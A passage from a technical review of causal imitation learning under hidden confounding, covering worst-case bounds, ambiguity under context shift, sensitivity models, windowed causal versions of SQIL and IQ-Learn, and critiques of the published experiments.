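*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended these bounds to long sequences of decisions. The expert's action depends on the state and on hidden noise, which may also affect the reward, the next state or both. The noise is drawn afresh at every step, so it can't represent a slippery road that lasts for the whole trip. The designer has to know whether the noise may affect the reward, the next state or both, but doesn't need a detailed causal diagram.

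| | Reward not confounded | Reward confounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Transitions not confounded** | Standard methods such as GAIL | CAIL-R |
| **Transitions confounded** | CAIL-T | No policy can guarantee a match |

CAIL-R and CAIL-T are their two algorithms. Both use P(x | s), which is how often the expert takes action x in state s. Let R̃ and T̃ be the average rewards and transition frequencies under the expert, and let R and T be the true ones when the learner acts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier argument gives

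P(x | s) R̃(s, x) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ P(x | s) R̃(s, x) + 1 − P(x | s)

P(x | s) T̃(s′ | s, x) ≤ T(s′ | s, x) ≤ P(x | s) T̃(s′ | s, x) + 1 − P(x | s)

The worst-case transitions give every next state its minimum probability and put the remaining probability on the state with the lowest value. Suppose the expert takes an action 60 percent of the time, and that the action then leads to a state worth 0.8 in 70 percent of cases and to one worth 0.2 in the rest. The average value under the recorded frequencies is 0.62. In the worst case, the better state has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the average is 0.45.

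Ruan and colleagues proved that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert's performance if the noise can affect both the reward and the next state, and every combination of state, action and outcome has some chance of occurring in the recordings. Under these conditions, one model that fits the recordings makes every policy do worse than the expert from every state. The proof works backward from the last step, where the model gives no reward when the learner's action differs from the one the expert would have taken. At earlier steps, the model also sends the learner to worse states. As with the graphical results, this concerns one possible model, and the learner may do better in the real environment.

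### When the guarantee holds

If only the reward is confounded, the learner can compute how often its policy will visit each state. Write ρ_π(s) and ρ_E(s) for the learner's and the expert's discounted number of visits. The learner then plays the usual game over a set 𝓡 of possible rewards, using the lower bound for its own reward:

v* = max over π of min over R̃ in 𝓡 of Σ R̃(s, x) P(x | s) ( π(x | s) ρ_π(s) − ρ_E(s) )

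If v* is at least 0 and 𝓡 contains the true R̃, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert in every model that fits the data. If only the transitions are confounded, the adversary also picks a transition table within the table's bounds.

Both algorithms modify GAIL. CAIL-R multiplies the discriminator's reward by P(x | s), so an action the expert rarely took in a state earns little reward. CAIL-T keeps the discriminator's reward unchanged but trains the policy on trajectories generated with the worst-case transitions.

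No learner could guarantee a match in the single-decision example, but over many steps a learner can make up the loss by reaching good states more often. This happens in one of Ruan and colleagues' test models, which has two states and two actions. Nearly all the reward comes from taking action 1 in state 0, which the expert does on 62 percent of visits. A learner that always takes action 1 there is guaranteed as much reward per visit as the expert gets, because the other action earned the expert almost nothing. From state 1, action 0 leads back to state 0 more often than action 1 does (68 percent against 51). The expert mixes the two, so a learner that always takes action 0 returns sooner on average. Calculated from the published probabilities with γ = 0.9, the expert's total reward is 2.63 and the learner's guaranteed total is 2.81.

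This calculation relies on knowing where the reward comes from, which an apprentice's recordings don't show. Suppose 𝓡 also includes a constant reward c for every state and action. The expert's total is then 10c, but no learner in this model can guarantee more than about 6.2c, so v* is negative. The same happens in any model where the expert's choice is uncertain in every state, because P(x | s) is then always below 1. Confounded transitions cause a similar problem if any reward is possible, because the learner then has to match the expert's occupancy measure under every allowed transition table. It can't do this because its own occupancy measure changes with the table.

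The policies from both algorithms are guaranteed to achieve expert performance only if the designer first restricts the possible rewards and checks that v* isn't negative. Ruan and colleagues describe the policies as guaranteed, but the algorithms follow GAIL in letting the discriminator choose almost any reward, so running them doesn't establish the guarantee.

### What the experiments measured

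In the paper's first experiment, both the reward and the transitions were confounded, and the learner did worse than the expert in all 1,000 randomly generated models. The test appears to score learners in the worst model that fits the data, so these failures illustrate the theorem but don't show how often confounding is so harmful. For one instance, the paper gives both the probabilities and the learner's margin relative to the expert, −1.9019. Scoring the most cautious policy in the worst-case model with γ = 0.9 gives nearly the same margin, −1.901 (2.16 for the learner and 4.06 for the expert). The causal method still did better than behavioral cloning and GAIL in this instance.

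Two other tests were closer to applications. In a driving task, the expert knew about hidden conditions, such as a slippery road, that also affected the reward. CAIL-R earned more reward than cloning or GAIL over 100 trajectories. The other test used intensive-care records in which hidden factors, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, might affect both the treatment and the patient's next state. CAIL-T did best of the three methods. But the records don't show what would have happened under treatments the doctors didn't choose, so the scores come from a simulation and depend on how it estimates those outcomes.

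### Recordings from a different population

Sometimes a variable is missing from the recordings but available when the learner acts, for instance because privacy rules removed it or engineers added a sensor for it later. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues studied this case in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the missing variable is a context that stays fixed throughout an episode. They also allowed the mix of contexts to differ between the recordings and deployment.

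A taxi version of their smallest example has two kinds of passenger, tourists and commuters. The driver takes tourists along the scenic route and commuters along the highway, and earns 1 for each satisfied passenger. The recordings show only the routes, but the learner will be told whether each passenger is a tourist or a commuter. If half the passengers are tourists, half the recorded trips are scenic. A learner that takes tourists along the highway and commuters along the scenic route would produce the same records, but it would earn 0 on every trip.

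These two policies form the ambiguity set, which contains every deterministic policy whose occupancy measure, averaged over contexts, matches the recordings. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that each policy in the set is optimal under some reward, so the learner can't rule any of them out from the recordings. The learner can hedge by drawing a policy from the set at random for each episode, which satisfies half the passengers in the taxi example.

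If 70 percent of passengers are tourists, the ambiguity disappears, because the recordings show 70 percent scenic trips and the reversed policy would produce only 30 percent. But this comparison works only if the recordings and the deployment have the same mix of passengers. If the recordings might come from a season with 30 percent tourists, they can't rule out the reversed policy, which would also produce 70 percent scenic trips in that season.

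Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that this problem is general when the mix of contexts can shift without limit and the context affects the reward but not the transitions. The recordings can then fit two policies, one optimal and the other the worst possible. In a simulated recommender system with 100 expert trajectories, imitation was optimal when the mix of users hadn't changed and got worse as the shift grew. When the mix was fully mirrored, the learner ended up with a catastrophic policy even though its training signal indicated success.

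They also identified several kinds of additional information that help:

- **The context affects only the transitions.** On a grid with changing walls, where the recordings omitted the wall positions, a shift in the walls made little difference. The theorem says that every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal in this case, but that seems too strong. Suppose walls block the goal in half the recorded episodes and in a tenth of the new ones. A learner that reaches the goal half the time can match the recordings, although it could have reached it 90 percent of the time.
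- **The context has a small effect on the reward.** If it changes the reward by at most ε per step and the mix doesn't shift, matching loses at most 2ε per step on average.
- **The shift is limited.** The designer assumes that the odds of each context differ by at most a factor of Γ between recordings and deployment. Suppose 70 percent of recorded trips are scenic and the learner now sees 60 percent tourists. The original policy requires the odds of a tourist to have changed by a factor of 1.6, and the reversed policy requires a factor of 3.5. Any Γ between these values rules out the reversed policy.
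- **The learner receives rewards in deployment.** It can then reweight the recorded trajectories to resemble its own and use them as guidance. This method converges to an optimal policy under any shift, provided every context occurs in the recordings.

The general theorem for limited shifts is much weaker than the taxi calculation. It guarantees that the expert's policy is among those whose visit frequencies are within Γ − 1 of the recorded ones. Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so once Γ reaches 2, the theorem rules out almost no policies.

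### Limiting the strength of the confounding

A similar limit can narrow the intervals for the driver with the hidden tail light. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, assumes that knowing the hidden variable changes the odds of the expert's action by at most a factor of Λ. At Λ = 1 there is no confounding, and as Λ grows, the intervals widen toward the worst-case bounds.

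In the recordings, accelerating went badly 10 percent of the time. For this example, the model implies that accelerating would have gone badly at most 10Λ percent of the time in the situations where the driver held back. Always accelerating therefore earns at least

1 − 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1Λ = 0.93 − 0.03Λ

for Λ up to 9. At Λ = 2 this equals the driver's 0.87. A designer who is confident that the tail light no more than doubles or halves the odds of accelerating can therefore guarantee a match, which was impossible without the limit. The calculation does need recorded rewards.

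The difficulty is choosing Λ. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the narrowest bounds such a model allows, but notes that they can guide decisions only if the model is correctly specified. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers set Λ from their prior beliefs. An instrument can sometimes provide a reference point. In a job training study where a lottery decided eligibility, the same paper compares the bounds for different values of Λ with those from the lottery. For sequences of decisions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that apply an odds limit at every step. These methods assume that the hidden variable is independent of the past given the current state, so they also exclude a road that stays slippery.

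*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information must be missing from the data if the expert is competent. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes. The method infers one reward for all the trajectories, then finds the smallest adjustments for each trajectory that make the actions look nearly optimal. In navigation tasks, the adjustments averaged 1.1 or 1.2 when the expert knew one hidden yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when it knew two.

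On real intensive-care records, the figure fell from 13.7 using only the time to 5.6 using every recorded variable. The 5.6 could reflect things the doctors knew but didn't record, or disagreement among doctors, which the method assumes doesn't occur. It also can't be converted into a value of Λ, because it depends on the reward model's settings.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

A guarantee of 0.63 isn't much use to someone who wants to match a driver whose reward is 0.87. It covers the case where every departure from the driver's choice ends badly, which few people would believe of a real road. Worst-case transitions loosen the bounds further over many steps. If rewards have no upper or lower limit, there may be no guarantee at all. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), which transfers an expert's behavior to a new environment,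 gives an example in which the worst-case objective diverges for every policy and so can't be used to choose among them.

The pessimistic model fits the recordings as well as any other, so ruling it out requires an assumption, such as a limit on Λ or a shorter list of possible rewards. More recordings of the same kind can't test that assumption, but different kinds of measurements sometimes help. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) uses noisy measurements of a hidden state as proxies for it and gives further assumptions under which these proxies identify the right policy.

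Worst-case planning can still help a designer choose a policy when no useful guarantee exists. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tested it on Atari games in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings that included the rewards. In their version of Pong, the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball to the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so center shots look better in the recordings than they are. To evaluate an action, their method assumes that whenever the demonstrator did something else, the action would have led to the lowest reward and the worst next state. The method beat the standard one in all twelve games.

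Loose bounds can also guide a learner that later practices in the environment. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) builds on work that turns bounds from confounded recordings into extra rewards for this practice. The extra rewards take a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so a poor bound can only slow the learner down. This again requires the true reward during practice.

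## Do the causal methods work on long tasks, and where does the diagram come from?

The sequential π-backdoor criterion of Kumor and colleagues can guarantee that a learner matches the expert, which bounds often can't, but it needs a full causal diagram. Their main test had two actions per episode. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) adapted the method to tasks with a thousand or more actions, such as a robot walking through a maze.

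### A sliding window of inputs

FindOx, the algorithm that chooses the inputs, works on a diagram with a node for every variable at every step. In a long task, anything that happened earlier may have influenced the current action, so the list of inputs grows with every step. The simulated ant in the new tests has about 40 observations and controls per step, so its policy could have about 40,000 inputs by step 1,000. The search also takes much longer on long tasks. Tagor and colleagues measured 7.1 seconds for a one-step task and 4.1 hours for a 2,000-step task.

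They therefore limit the inputs to the last k steps:

1. Draw the diagram for a short version of the task, with k + 1 steps.
2. Run FindOx on it. If no suitable inputs exist, report that the task isn't imitable and stop.
3. Note how many steps before its action each chosen input occurs.
4. Use the same pattern at every step of the full task, and drop anything more than k steps old.

With k = 10, the ant's policy has roughly 400 inputs regardless of the task's length. Tagor and colleagues proved that inputs that satisfy the sequential criterion on the short version also satisfy it on the full task, under two assumptions. The diagram must have the same structure at every step, and no influence may reach back more than k steps, including influence through chains of hidden common causes.

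These chains make the limit on influence much stricter than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, each step has an observation O and an action X, and every arrow spans a single step. Hidden causes link each O to the next O, each X to the next X, and the last O to the reward Y. For a task of five steps and a window of k = 1, this path is a problem:

X₅ ↔ X₄ ← X₃ → O₄ ↔ O₅ ↔ Y

X₄, O₄ and O₅ are colliders inside the window, so conditioning on them opens the path. Only X₃ could block it, and X₃ is too old. Tagor and colleagues say that k = 2 solves this. It does block that path, but the hidden links recur at every step, so another path gets around the larger window:

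X₅ ↔ X₄ ↔ X₃ ← X₂ → O₃ ↔ O₄ ↔ O₅ ↔ Y

In a long enough task, a path of this kind gets around any fixed window.

A hidden variable that carries over from step to step causes the same trouble. In the ant task used by Tagor and colleagues, the learner can't see which way the ant's body faces. The direction at each step depends on the direction one step earlier, so it links the expert's first action to its last. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't cover this task, though Tagor and colleagues consider their assumptions natural in physics simulators, where the next state depends only on the present one. They do warn that persistent hidden goals and slowly drifting conditions violate the assumption.

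### SQIL and IQ-Learn

Errors can still compound when a policy has the right inputs. In the larger ant maze, a causal clone followed the expert's route for a while, then drifted off it and couldn't get back. Causal GAIL learns only from its latest attempts, so until some of them get deep into the maze, the discriminator gives it no useful signal about the last part. Tagor and colleagues turned to two methods that store demonstrations and old attempts and keep learning from both.

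*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), short for soft Q imitation learning, replaces the learned reward with fixed rewards of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step the learner takes. The learner trains on equal numbers of each, using the softened planning of maximum causal entropy IRL. A step off the expert's route earns nothing, but a state that leads back to the route still has value, which gives the learner an incentive to return that ordinary cloning lacks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and ignoring the bonus for randomness, a state two steps away from a demonstrated state of value V has a value of 0.81V.

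As the learner improves, the same state-action pairs appear with both labels. The average reward of a pair is then ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the expert's share of the visits. GAIL needs a discriminator to estimate this share, whereas SQIL gets it from the labels. In tests on video games and simulated robots, Reddy and colleagues found that SQIL did better than cloning and about as well as GAIL.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the fact that a single function Q(s, a) can stand for both a policy and a reward:

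π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ),  r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

As before, V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1. Then V is 2.31, and the policy picks the better action 73 percent of the time. If both actions lead to states with V = 1 and γ is 0.9, their implied rewards are 1.1 and 0.1. Because of this correspondence between Q-values and rewards, IQ-Learn can maximize one concave function of Q instead of training a reward and a policy against each other. On Atari games, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods, with a third as much interaction with the games.

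The causal versions replace the state s with the windowed inputs and change nothing else. (The main text of *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* prints a loss for causal IQ-Learn that would push the implied reward of the expert's steps toward zero. The pseudocode has a more sensible loss, which raises the reward of those steps and penalizes large rewards of either sign.)

### Mazes with wind and tremors

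In the tests, an ant with eight controls has 1,000 steps to reach a goal in a maze, and a humanoid with 21 controls has 2,000. Hidden wind pushes the ant, affects the reward and deflects a compass. The expert sees which way its body faces, while the learner has only the compass. For the humanoid, hidden tremors replace the wind, a vibration sensor replaces the compass, and the learner can't see how fast the body is moving. Tagor and colleagues trained the expert programs partly on the true reward, and these experts don't observe the wind or tremors either.

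The paper compares cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn, each in an ordinary version that uses every observation and a causal version that ignores the compass or vibration sensor. At test time, the wind and tremors followed a different distribution than in the demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each learner reached the goal.

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
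|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Causal IQ-Learn | 84.3 | 58.9 | 19.1 | 3.0 |
| Causal SQIL | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Causal cloning | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Causal GAIL | 74.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best ordinary method | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

On the ant mazes, the gap between causal and ordinary methods is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking among the causal methods is less certain, because the reported standard error leaves out variation between training runs. For the large ant maze it is 1.6 points, which is what we'd expect from counting successes in 1,000 episodes.

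Another experiment in the paper suggests that this variation is large. Tagor and colleagues trained the learners at four levels of compass deflection. The causal learners don't use the compass, so their task was the same at every level. Yet in the large maze, causal IQ-Learn's success rate ranged from 46.8 to 58.9 percent and causal SQIL's from 45.0 to 54.6 percent. Averaged over the four levels, their rates are about 52 and 50 percent, so most of the 14-point gap in the table disappears, and neither average beats the expert. Causal cloning stayed near 40 percent throughout, so the two newer methods still outperform it.

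A test that gave the ant more time supports the same conclusion. With 1,500 steps, causal IQ-Learn's success rate in the large maze fell from 58.9 to 32.4 percent, although extra time doesn't make a maze harder. Causal SQIL's rate hardly changed.

We can conclude little from the large humanoid maze, because the expert failed 93 percent of the time and each learner had only 100 episodes. Causal SQIL and causal cloning each succeeded eight times, ordinary cloning five times, and causal IQ-Learn three times.

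It's also unclear how much history the ordinary methods received. The paper describes their input as the full observation at each step, but lists the same lookback window for both versions. If they received only the current observation, some of the gap comes from missing history. History matters in the large ant maze, where most causal methods did markedly worse without it, and also with a window of 100 steps.

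### Confounding or a change in the weather?

During training, when the wind followed the same distribution as in the demonstrations, the ordinary methods earned about as much reward as the causal ones, and sometimes slightly more. Their performance collapsed only when the wind changed. The π-backdoor criterion guarantees that the learner matches the expert in the system that produced the demonstrations, so it applies to the situation before the change. The benchmark therefore combines confounding with a shift in the hidden variables. Tennenholtz and colleagues had shown that such a shift can ruin imitation even when the learner sees the context.

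An example in the paper's appendix lets us separate the two effects. An expert at a junction chooses between a sheltered route, which succeeds three quarters of the time, and an exposed route, which succeeds only when there is no wind. In the recordings the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two thirds of the time. The learner can't see which way the expert faces, but it has a compass that points the wrong way whenever the wind blows.

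| Policy | Average reward, same wind as in the recordings | Average reward, wind three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that uses the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Likeliest action given the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Always the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Confounding alone lowers the compass-using clone's performance by 0.029, which would be easy to miss in a noisy evaluation. The learner that always takes the most likely action loses 0.062 in the original wind, but 0.187 compared with the expert once the wind picks up. Weighting some recorded situations more than others, as many methods for distribution shift do, wouldn't help, because Tagor and colleagues proved that the most likely action for a given compass reading stays the same whatever weight that reading gets.

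The clone that ignores the compass still matches the expert in stronger wind because the direction the expert faces is unrelated to the wind, so the recorded action frequencies are still right. The criterion doesn't guarantee this in general. If new conditions change how often the expert takes each action given the learner's inputs, a clone of the old choices may no longer match.

The compass does more harm as it becomes more misleading. At 15 percent of the full deflection, ordinary GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn reached the goal in about 80 percent of episodes in the medium ant maze, close to the rates of their causal versions. Ordinary GAIL did slightly better than causal GAIL. At 50 percent of the full deflection, ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn never reached the goal. A slightly unreliable sensor can therefore be worth using, and always excluding it can discard useful information.

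Tagor and colleagues also concede that hiding the ant's orientation breaks the condition for exact imitation. If the diagram marks the orientation as hidden, step 2 of their procedure should report that the task isn't imitable. They defend the chosen inputs as a good approximation, and the results support that, but no theorem guarantees that these learners will match the expert. An engineer who expected the compass to become unreliable might have left it out of the inputs without drawing a diagram.

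### What an error in the diagram costs

Tagor and colleagues knew the correct diagram because they had built the mazes. They list the need for a correct diagram as a limitation, and Pfrommer and colleagues call it a strong assumption in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. Engineers can often supply part of a diagram. They know, for example, that the brake turns on the dashboard light and the light doesn't apply the brake. It is much harder to know that two variables share no hidden cause.

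Leaving out an arrow is more dangerous than adding an extra one. A policy that passes the test on a diagram with extra arrows is still safe, although the test may reject a problem the learner could have solved. A missing arrow can let a bad policy pass. In the earlier problem with two hidden coins, one coin affects both the observation Z and the reward. If the designer overlooks that link, cloning with Z passes the π-backdoor test, and the learner earns 1/3 while the expert earns 1/2.

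This mistake can't be detected from the recordings, because they don't include the reward. For the same reason, recordings can't be used to check any link to an unrecorded reward in apprenticeship learning. Someone has to know what the reward depends on, at least well enough to rule out some hidden causes.

Links between recorded variables are easier to check. A missing link often implies that two variables are independent once we condition on certain others, and a statistical test can contradict this. Zeng and colleagues' test for instruments is one example. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because several diagrams can imply the same independences. For example, if two variables measured at the same moment are related, either could affect the other, or a hidden variable could affect both.

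Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the diagram from many such tests. They commonly assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the diagram requires it, never by coincidence. The horn example breaks this assumption. The horn affects both the driver's action and the traffic, yet the horn and the traffic are independent in the film, since all four combinations of the two are equally common. A discovery algorithm would therefore leave out the link between them. No backdoor path would remain, the criterion would allow cloning, and the learner would earn 0.5 instead of the driver's 1. The independence arises only because the wind, which also affects the traffic, blows exactly half the time. If it blew only one time in ten, the link between the horn and the traffic would be obvious.

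de Haan and colleagues ruled out a standard discovery method, the PC algorithm, because their control tasks also violate faithfulness: conditioning on the past makes even real causes look unrelated to the expert's action.

### Experimenting on the expert or the learner

Pfrommer and colleagues use an experiment to learn what recordings alone can't show. The experimenter sets the starting state at random and then records the expert. Their algorithm keeps an observation if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that observation and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards, and it masks the rest. If the starting state weren't random, whatever determined it could make unrelated variables move together, and the algorithm would keep more observations than necessary.

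The algorithm provably never masks an observation the expert uses if the expert follows the same rule at every step, reacts within a known time, and uses only observations that reflect the underlying state. The proof also assumes faithfulness and that each observation describes one thing. It covers misleading observations in the recordings but not variables that only the expert sees.

De Haan and colleagues search by experimenting on the learner, trying different masks and comparing the rewards. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, or about a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong. They made the search manageable by scoring each input separately and adding the scores. This works less well if each input mixes several things together. When they scrambled the inputs of the hill-climbing task, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used rewards, and from −140 to −165 when it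 used the expert's answers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the same idea to a simulated pair of robot arms that pass a cube from one to the other. Six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, lay on the table during training. Removing them made a standard policy perform much worse. The policy with masked image features performed far better without them, and about as well as one trained on deliberately varied scenes.

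Chen and colleagues argue that the image features don't need to be separated first. They prove that the expert's action is still a well-defined function of its causes when the features influence one another. But if every feature mixes the target cube with the other cubes, no mask can remove only the other cubes. The support for their claim therefore comes mainly from the simulation.

The goal in these experiments is to identify what the expert responded to, which is the right goal for causal confusion. With confounding, the learner needs to know which variables it should use itself, and these can differ from the expert's. In the navigation example, the learner had to use the visible queue, which the driver had ignored, and avoid the screen, which the driver had followed, so a perfect list of the driver's inputs would have led the learner to the wrong choice.

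### Highways and hospitals

Most tests with real data have kept part of the problem artificial. Zhang and colleagues' highway test, for example, combined real car speeds with an invented reward and hidden weather. Besides the GTA V results, de Haan and colleagues cite two driving projects in which giving a clone more history made it drive worse, but neither project attributed this specifically to causal confusion.

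Hospital records are a more natural case of confounding. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) studies sepsis treatment in intensive care over the 72 hours after onset, and says that doctors probably used information missing from the database. The clinical literature discusses aspects of a patient's condition that the data leave out. This knowledge gives a designer reason to add two-headed arrows to the diagram, but the criterion needs reasons to leave arrows out, and this knowledge provides none.

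*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) tested a learner on decisions to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. It used three groups of 2,000 patients, two for training and one for testing. In the training groups, patients with an otherwise irrelevant condition were ventilated more often, so a clone might learn to rely on that condition. The test measured how often the learner agreed with the doctors' decisions for the third group. It couldn't measure how patients would have fared under the learner's decisions, because nobody had carried them out.

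Measuring how often a learner agrees with the expert can reveal a cue that stops working in another hospital, but it can't show whether the learner has handled confounding. In the problem with two hidden coins, the clone that uses Z matches the expert's choice two thirds of the time but earns only 1/3, while the clone that ignores Z matches it half the time and earns 1/2.
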